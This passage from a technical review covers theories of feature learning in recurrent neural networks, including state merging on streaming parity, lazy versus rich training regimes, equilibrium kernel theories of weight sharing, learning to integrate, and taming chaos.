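A small example shows why merging leads to correct answers on long strings. Suppose that a network has trained only on strings of up to three symbols, and that the state after 101 has merged with the state after 0, and the state after 010 with the state after 1. Now give it the string 101101:

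| String so far | 1 | 10 | 101 | 1011 | 10110 | 101101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same state as after | 1 | 10 | 0 | 01 | 1 | 11 |
| Output | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even |

The last three strings are longer than any in training, but the network represents each of them as it would a short string from training. Once every string of the maximum training length has merged with a shorter one in this way, no input can lead to a state that did not occur in training, and the network's answer is correct at any length.

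In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of hidden states merged, and the two states in each pair had the same correct answer for every continuation. Many other pairs with this property never merged, so the final automaton had far more than two states. A standard algorithm for removing redundant states reduced it to the two-state machine. The average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the mergers weren't a side effect of all activity shrinking.

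### Why states merge, and why they separate first

Two nearby hidden states may have the same correct answers for all $M$ continuations in the training data. If the states are a distance $d$ apart and the output after continuation $i$ has slope $D_i$ along the line between them, their predictions differ by $D_i d$. Training must remove this difference, either by bringing the states together or by making the output insensitive to the gap.

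van Rossem and Saxe treat the states and the output functions as free to move independently, with effective learning rates $\eta_h$ and $\eta_y$. Gradient flow then shrinks both $d$ and the slopes while keeping one quantity constant:

$$Q = d^2 - M\,\frac{\eta_h}{\eta_y}\,\overline{D^2},$$

where $\overline{D^2}$ is the average of $D_i^2$ over continuations. At the end of training $D_i d = 0$. If $Q$ is positive, the slopes vanish and the states stay apart. If $Q$ is negative, the distance vanishes and the states merge. The two-weight model in the first section has the same structure, since $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant there and decides where training ends.

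The initial weights set the sign of $Q$. If the recurrent step shrinks distances by an average factor $G < 1$, then $d^2$ starts out roughly proportional to $G^m$, where $m$ is the length of the shorter string. The slopes depend on $n_{\min}$, the length of the shortest continuation, in the same way. The condition for merging becomes

$$C < M\,G^{\,n_{\min} - m},$$

where $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Smaller initial weights, more data and longer strings all make merging more likely. The experiments agree: mergers appeared only once the shorter string of a pair had reached a certain length.

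Training went through two phases. At first the weights were so small that nearly all strings gave almost the same hidden state, and the extracted automaton had only a few states. The automaton then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string, which amounts to memorising the answers. At about the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and the error fell at the same time for strings of all longer lengths.

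The tree phase separates hidden states that later have to merge. A refined version of the model attributes this to the states moving at different speeds. A string of ten symbols uses the recurrent weights ten times, so a weight change moves its hidden state about five times as far as that of a two-symbol string. When both states drift in the same direction, the faster one moves farther, so the gap between them widens until the force that closes it dominates. Consistent with this explanation, pairs of strings with very different lengths separated before merging more often than pairs of similar length.

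The model describes only two states at a time and ignores that all strings share the same weights. Its linear approximation of the output was fairly accurate, with the next-order term at least ten times smaller for the pairs that merged.

### A fixed kernel cannot merge states

Because the overlaps between hidden states stay fixed in the NTK limit, so do the distances, and two states that start apart stay apart.

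This limits the RNTK on the parity task. The kernel aligns two strings at their last symbols, so the unpaired early symbols of the longer string affect it only through their vector norms. Van Rossem and Saxe encode 0 and 1 as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which both have norm 1. The kernel between a string of 50 symbols and any training string of up to ten is therefore the same whatever the first 40 symbols are.

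If the output starts at zero, kernel regression gives the same answer for all $2^{40}$ strings that end in the same ten symbols. Half of these strings have an odd number of 1s, so its accuracy on random strings of this length is exactly 50%. More training strings of the same lengths can't help, because the training set already contains every string of those lengths.

Van Rossem and Saxe varied the size of the initial weights and the number of training strings, trained every network until it fitted its training data, and then tested it on 30 strings of 100 symbols. With large initial weights or too little data, the networks kept the complete tree and scored about 50%. With small initial weights and enough data, they scored 100%, and the boundary between the two outcomes was sharp.

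One would expect this pattern if merging needs the rich regime, and they note the resemblance to lazy and rich learning. But they identify the two regimes by the number of states and the accuracy, and don't track the weight change or the NTK. The networks with large initial weights failed as a lazy network would, which doesn't prove that their kernels stayed fixed.

The result also held for networks trained on randomly generated automata with up to seven states and for networks with the hyperbolic tangent, so it isn't specific to parity or ReLU. In a small transformer trained on modular subtraction, the attention patterns showed clear merging, but the hidden states did not.

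All these tasks have a small number of exact states, though. An automaton may be a poor description of a network that has to track a continuous quantity, such as the angle in the memory-pro task, where a slightly wrong state can drift further at every step.

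## Theories of feature learning in recurrent networks, 2022 to 2026

Van Rossem and Saxe's model of merging follows only two hidden states at a time. A fuller theory has to describe all the hidden states at once, as the RNTK does, but it must also let training change them. Since 2022, researchers have built such theories for some recurrent networks by treating the kernel as one of the unknowns.

### Solving for the kernel and the learning signal together

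Bordelon and Pehlevan developed this approach for wide feedforward networks in 2022. Under µP, the units of an infinitely wide network affect one another only through averages over all units. Training changes each unit through a learning signal that depends on the errors and the current representation kernel. The kernel is an average over the units that the signal has changed, so the theory solves for the signal and the kernel together.

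The equations that describe this loop throughout training are complicated. It's easier to describe the network after very long training with weight decay and random noise, when its weights have settled into a stable distribution.

The smallest example is a linear network with one hidden layer, the single input $x = 1$ and the target $y$. Suppose that without data, weight decay and noise would keep each hidden activity at variance $u$ and each readout weight at variance $v/n^2$. Let $R$ be the average squared hidden activity, which is a representation kernel with one entry. A random readout gives an output of variance $vR/n$, so it reaches $y$ more easily when $R$ is large. In a wide network that fits its target exactly, this favours units with large activity. The strength $q$ of this effect and the kernel obey

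$$q = \frac{y^2}{vR^2}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{1/u - q}.$$

The first equation gives the learning signal for a given kernel, and the second gives the kernel for a given signal. Setting $q = 0$ freezes the kernel at $R = u$. Solving both gives

$$R = \frac u2\Big(1+\sqrt{1+4\lambda}\Big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{y^2}{uv},$$

so the kernel doubles at $\lambda = 2$ and triples at $\lambda = 6$. In a recurrent network, $R$ becomes a matrix with an entry for every pair of sequences and time steps.

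### Learning to integrate

One can follow training itself if the network is linear and the task simple enough. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues study a network that runs in continuous time,

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}Wh + U x(t), \qquad f = \frac1n V\cdot h .$$

The leak term $-h$ makes activity fade over one unit of time if nothing sustains it. The input is white noise. The target is a weighted sum of past inputs, where an input from time $t$ ago has weight $e^{-c_* t}$, so the network needs a memory that lasts about $1/c_*$. All initial weights are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the output and learning rates follow a feature-learning scaling.

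When $\sigma$ is small, training has two phases. In the first, $U$ and $V$ grow and become parallel, just as small weights became balanced in Cohen-Karlik and colleagues' networks. $W$ gains a rank-one part in the same direction, and one of its eigenvalues leaves the disc of radius $\sigma$ containing the rest. The time this takes grows only logarithmically as $\sigma$ shrinks. For $c_* = 0.2$, the paper's formula gives about 1.9 units of training time at $\sigma = 0.2$ and 3.3 at $\sigma = 0.02$.

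After that, the network behaves like a single unit with response $a^2e^{-ct}$, where $a$ is the common size of $U$ and $V$ along their shared direction and $1-c$ is the escaped eigenvalue. The loss depends on only these two numbers:

$$\mathcal L(a,c) = \frac{a^4}{2c} - \frac{2a^2}{c+c_*} + \frac{1}{2c_*}.$$

Its minimum is at $a=1$ and $c=c_*$. In simulations with 250 units, and so 63,000 weights, the escaped eigenvalue closely followed the prediction.

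Long memories appear suddenly. If $a$ stays at 1 and the target needs a very long memory ($c_*\to0$), the equation for $c$ has the solution $c^3 = c_0^3 - \tfrac92\tau$, where $\tau$ is training time. Starting from $c_0 = 1$, the network's memory $1/c$ develops as follows:

| Share of training time elapsed | 0% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, in units of the leak time | 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 10 |

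Earlier experiments on recurrent networks had found long plateaus followed by rapid learning, and this is perhaps the simplest model that produces them.

### The same task in the lazy regime

Bordelon and colleagues also solve the lazy version exactly, so this is one of the few tasks on which the same recurrent network has both a kernel theory and a feature-learning theory. They write the infinite-width NTK for two lags $t$ and $t'$ using Bessel functions. Expanded as a series, it is

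$$K(t,t') = \sigma^2\sum_{j\ge0}(j+2)\,\sigma^{2j}\,p_j(t)\,p_j(t'), \qquad p_j(t) = \frac{t^j e^{-t}}{j!}.$$

Here $p_j$ is the time course of a signal that has passed through $W$ exactly $j$ times. The coefficients $(j+2)\sigma^{2j}$ are the same as in the RNTK of a linear network. Unlike the kernel that Emami and colleagues found, this one connects different lags, because the leak lets part of the state persist without passing through $W$.

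The series also shows which targets a lazy network can learn. The target is

$$e^{-c_*t} = \sum_j (1-c_*)^j\,p_j(t),$$

and the squared weight change needed to produce it is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{j+2}\left(\frac{1-c_*}{\sigma}\right)^{2j}.$$

This sum is finite only if $1-\sigma < c_* < 1+\sigma$, the threshold that Bordelon and colleagues prove. Outside this range, the network must leave the lazy regime to match the target. Since $\sigma$ must also be below 1 to keep the initial activity stable, the longest memory a lazy network can learn is about $1/(1-\sigma)$, or 2 leak times at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 50 at $\sigma = 0.98$. In experiments with 250 units, the recurrent weights changed more once the target fell outside the range. This increase was gradual, as expected at finite width and with limited training.

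For an oscillating target, $e^{-c_*t}\cos(\omega_*t)$, the lazy condition is $\sqrt{(1-c_*)^2+\omega_*^2}<\sigma$. In the paper's example, $c_* = 0.1$ and $\omega_* = 1$, so the left side is about 1.35 and no stable lazy network can learn this target, though a network with small initial weights can. At $\sigma = 0.05$, two eigenvalues left the disc one after the other along the negative real axis, collided, and moved off the axis as a pair.

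The theory does not predict how the pair of eigenvalues escapes the disc. Bordelon and colleagues placed two eigenvalues outside it by hand, then reproduced their later movement with a two-unit network. On a target with three different decay rates, the escaping eigenvalues repeatedly collided and separated, and no reduced description of that case exists yet.

### What a linear network learns first

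In *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025) examine the order in which a network learns a task with many input and output patterns. They describe the data by singular values, which measure how strongly particular input patterns go with particular output patterns. They find that the network learns larger singular values faster, and that it also learns those occurring later in the sequence faster.

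In a single unit with recurrent weight $w = 0.5$, an input five steps back contributes 1/32 as much to the gradient for the input weight as an equally informative input at the last step. The kernel limit has a similar bias toward short memory, but here $w$ can grow during training and weaken the bias. *Dynamics and Representation Structure of Local Approximations to Gradient-Based Learning* uses a similar separation into independent patterns to compare backpropagation through time with learning rules that omit some of its terms.

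Noise inside the network also affects what it learns. In the noise-free integrator, the direction that $U$, $V$ and $W$ settle on depends only on the initial weights. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, add noise to the hidden state, with a different strength $s$ in each direction. Without a penalty on the weights, and with the leak rate set to 1, the weights along a direction at first grow at the rate

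$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{16}+\frac{1}{(1+c_*)^2}}-\frac s4 .$$

For $c_* = 0.25$, the growth rate is 0.80 with almost no noise, 0.59 at $s=1$ and 0.28 at $s=4$. After ten units of training time, the weights in the least noisy direction have grown about eight times as much as those at $s=1$. The network therefore builds its memory in the least noisy direction, even if the task does not favor that direction.

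Noise also removes the balance between $U$ and $V$. A larger $U$ and a smaller $V$ leave the average response unchanged but reduce the noise in the output, so without a weight penalty, training keeps increasing $U$ and shrinking $V$. If something limits the size of the weights and the noise is strong enough, the best solution is to output nothing.

### A threshold for weight sharing

Bauer and colleagues use the equilibrium approach to compare networks that share recurrent weights across steps with networks that have separate weights for each step. Both follow µP and train with weight decay and independent noise on every update until the weight distribution stops changing. Without data, the input weights would have variance $u/m$, the recurrent weights $w/n$ and the readout weights $v/n^2$, where $m$ is the number of input entries.

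For linear units, the representation kernel $H$ of the trained network minimises

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\!\big[Y(vH+\kappa)^{-1}\big] + \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\!\big[H\Sigma^{-1}\big] - \tfrac12\ln\frac{|H|}{|\Sigma|},$$

where $Y$ holds the products of the targets and $\kappa$ is the noise level. The first term covers only supervised steps, those with a target, and favours kernels that make the targets easy to read out. The others penalise any difference between $H$ and $\Sigma$, the covariance that random weights would produce from the previous step's hidden states:

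$$\Sigma_{t,s} = w\,H_{t-1,s-1} + \frac um\, x_{t-1}\cdot x_{s-1}.$$

Without weight sharing, the term $wH_{t-1,s-1}$ is missing whenever $t\neq s$, as in the RNTK's recursion. This is the only difference in the theory between networks with and without weight sharing.

Consider a task with one input at the start and one target $y$ at step $T$, so that there are $T-1$ hidden states in between. The strength of the learning signal is

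$$\lambda = \frac{y^2}{v\,w^{T-2}\,u},$$

the squared target relative to the scales of the weights. The equations always have a solution in which hidden states at different steps are uncorrelated, and it is the same with and without sharing. For one training sequence and negligible noise, each step in this solution multiplies the variance by $r$ times as much as random weights would, where

$$r^{T-1}(r-1) = \lambda .$$

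For $T = 2$ this is the quadratic equation from the one-layer example. Since $r$ is above 1, the hidden states change during training, so the two architectures can learn features and still have identical representations and predictions.

For larger $\lambda$, this solution is unstable in the recurrent network. The change is easiest to see at $T=4$ with $u = w = 1$, where the three hidden states have variances $r$, $r^2$ and $r^3$. Let the last two have a small covariance $d$. Their log-probability, per unit, then changes by

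$$\frac{d^2}{2}\cdot\frac{r-2}{2r^5}\ \text{ with shared weights,}\qquad -\frac{d^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{r^5}\ \text{ without.}$$

Fewer arrangements of the units have correlated states, which always works against correlation. In the recurrent network, a second effect favors it. Training has made the last state larger than random weights would, and a matrix that stretches one shared direction at every step can produce this larger state more easily. The second effect is stronger once $r > 2$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 2^3 = 8$. It is absent with separate weights, so the hidden states stay uncorrelated however strong the signal.

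Above the threshold the covariance grows like $\sqrt{\lambda-8}$, so the transition is continuous, with the same exponent of ½ as in the simplest theories of magnets near their critical temperature. At the transition, $W$ also gains an eigenvalue outside its random disc. Bauer and colleagues trained the weights of networks with 2,048 units directly, and the measured covariance closely followed the theory. Longer sequences also have a transition, but no formula is known for its position.

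Temporal alignment doesn't necessarily improve predictions. The output depends only on the kernel at the last hidden state. In a test with four perpendicular inputs and two labels, both networks grouped the inputs by label at that state. Their predictions were similar even above the threshold, where only the recurrent network had aligned its states across time.

Bauer and colleagues extend the kernel result that weight sharing has no effect when the output comes from the last state. They find that sharing also has no effect in a network that learns features from a weak signal. With a strong signal, sharing changes the representation but hardly changes the function. The two results have different baselines, because their lazy limit is the NNGP kernel and they do not compute the NTK.

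### Filling in unsupervised steps

Sharing matters more when the network has to produce a whole sequence. In a second task, the network receives a two-dimensional vector at the start and has to output one of its coordinates as the vector rotates by a fixed angle at each step. The training data contain one starting vector, with targets at only some of the steps.

A network with separate weights for each step learned the supervised steps and predicted zero at the others. The recurrent network reproduced the whole curve from a few supervised steps, and its matrix $W$ gained a pair of eigenvalues matching the rotation. The network with separate weights did worse even though it can represent every function the recurrent network can.

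The formula for $\Sigma$ explains the difference. If the targets make the hidden states at steps 2 and 3 correlated, then $\Sigma_{3,4} = wH_{2,3}$ makes the states at steps 3 and 4 correlated too, even if step 4 has no target, because the network applies the same weight matrix at both steps. With separate weights, $\Sigma_{3,4}$ is zero. The prediction at a step is a weighted sum of its kernel entries with the supervised steps, so it is zero if those entries are all zero.

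Bauer and colleagues support this account by expanding the kernel in powers of the label strength. The first-order change is essentially the same for both architectures. At second order, the recurrent network's change contains a sum over intermediate steps, so two steps can become correlated through a third.

Filling in the unsupervised steps takes both shared weights and hidden states that change during training. Weight sharing alone would not be enough, because the NTK of Emami and colleagues' linear network connects only equal lags, and here each output step is at a different lag from the single input. A very wide lazy network of that kind would therefore leave the unsupervised steps at their initial values, close to zero, as a network with separate weights does.

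The evidence is clear but limited to simple settings. The analytical results assume linear units, and the tasks use orthogonal inputs or a single input pattern. The independent noise used in training only approximates ordinary minibatch noise. The transition also appeared with an S-shaped nonlinearity, which gives some support beyond the linear case. In a nonlinear network trained to produce a ten-step sinusoid, the measured kernel approached the predicted one as the width grew.

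### Taming chaos

Nonlinear networks can do things that linear ones cannot, such as sustain an oscillation without input. In *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, Clark, Bordelon and colleagues develop the equilibrium theory for networks with a hyperbolic tangent nonlinearity. They multiply the recurrent weights by a gain $g$ and divide the output by a constant $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is near zero, training changes only the readout. A larger $\gamma$ forces the hidden activity to align with the readout, which requires the recurrent weights to change.

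At negligible training noise, the representation kernel $C$ minimises

$$S(C) = S_{\text{random}}(C) + \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(C^{-1}C_y\big),$$

where $S_{\text{random}}$ comes from the theory of random networks and $C_y$ holds the products of the target outputs at different times. Clark and colleagues write that the theory of Bauer and colleagues has no counterpart to $\gamma$. But the readout scale $v$ enters that theory exactly where $1/\gamma^2$ enters this one. The papers differ mainly in what they vary and in whether they solve the fully nonlinear case.

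In a linear network, the theory shows how training changes the power of the hidden activity at each frequency $\omega$. With white-noise input,

$$C(\omega) = \frac{1+2\rho g^2+\sqrt{1+4\rho(1+\omega^2)}}{2\,(1+\omega^2-g^2-\rho g^4)}, \qquad \rho = \gamma^2C_y(\omega).$$

In one of the paper's examples, the target has power 1 at $\omega = 1$ and about 0.01 at $\omega = 0$. With $g^2 = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the activity triples from 0.67 to 2.0 at $\omega = 1$ but rises only from 2.00 to 2.04 at $\omega = 0$.

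The main nonlinear test used gains $g$ above 1, at which an untrained network is chaotic. Each network of 2,500 units learned to output one period of a sine and a cosine, lasting ten time constants, and then ran without input until time 50. Training error was low at all settings of $g$ and $\gamma$. After the training window, networks with small $\gamma$ went back to chaos, whereas those with $\gamma$ above a critical value settled into a repeating cycle. The critical value rose with $g$, and the theory predicted it accurately.

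This is another case of extrapolation beyond the training length, like the streaming parity task. Training error again doesn't predict which networks will succeed, but here the theory does, from the gain and $\gamma$. The recurrent matrix remains mostly random, with a pair of eigenvalues that lies outside the disc containing the others and produces the oscillation.

Clark and colleagues then trained networks of 1,024 units to reproduce the activity of eight of a monkey's muscles during 27 different reaching movements. The networks performed the task well at nearly every setting. When training barely changed the recurrent weights, the networks' hidden activity was a poor match for recordings from the monkey's motor cortex. For most settings with $g$ above 1, the match was best at $\gamma$ around 0.1 and got worse at larger values. The comparison covers one animal and one task, and how clearly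 the match declines at large $\gamma$ depends on the similarity measure.

### Learning only the readout

Both equilibrium theories describe networks after training. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vaidya, 2026) instead follows a nonlinear network during training, as it leaves the chaotic regime, but keeps the recurrent weights fixed. Only the readout learns, slowly, to produce a constant target. Fixed random weights feed the output back to all the units, so changes in the readout still alter the hidden states.

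Scale the output so that the target is 1, call its current value $\hat y$, and let $z$ be a unit's input, with variance $Q$ across units. The chaos ends when

$$1 = g^2\,\mathbb E\big[\phi'(z)^2\big], \qquad Q = g^2\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(z)^2\big]+\hat y^2 .$$

The first condition also marks the edge of chaos in an untrained network, where one reaches it by changing $g$. Here $g$ is fixed, and the growing output drives the units towards the flat parts of the hyperbolic tangent. The units' average slope falls until the fluctuations can no longer sustain themselves. At $g = 1.3$ this happens when the output reaches a fifth of its target, at $\hat y = 0.2$. The learning rate affects when the output reaches this critical value, but not the value itself.

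Simulations with 5,000 units agreed with the predicted course of learning, but only after Vaidya shifted the 33 runs in time to line them up. The runs started learning at different times, whereas the theory gives a single curve and cannot predict when any one network will start.

### What the theories cannot yet predict

None of these theories covers gated networks or predicts how long a nonlinear recurrent network takes to learn when its recurrent weights are trained. The equilibrium theories leave out time, and the theories that include it assume linear units or fixed recurrent weights. It is an open question whether ordinary training, with an adaptive optimiser and a fixed number of steps, ends near the equilibrium solution.

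These theories also don't predict error on new sequences as a function of the number of training sequences, which kernel theory often can. The theory of learning to integrate and its noisy version assume unlimited data, and the rotation and sine tasks test only new time steps. The theories therefore can't yet predict how much less data a recurrent network needs on a realistic task because of feature learning.

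Solving the equations also takes a lot of computation. The kernel has an entry for every pair of points, where a point is one sequence at one time step, so 1,000 sequences of 100 steps would need ten billion entries. A nonlinear theory also has to average over the distribution of unit activity at every iteration. Clark and colleagues could not solve their equations for the reaching task, which has only 27 conditions. For that task, the theory guarantees that a large-width limit exists and suggests what effect $\gamma$ should have, but the results come from trained networks.

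Infinite-width theories may be inaccurate for long sequences even where their equations are solvable. Bauer and colleagues assume that the number of steps is much smaller than the width $n$. Seleznova found that in linear recurrences with random weights, infinite-width results already fail at around $\sqrt n$ steps. Nobody has worked out the sequence length at which they fail for a network whose recurrent weights have learned features.
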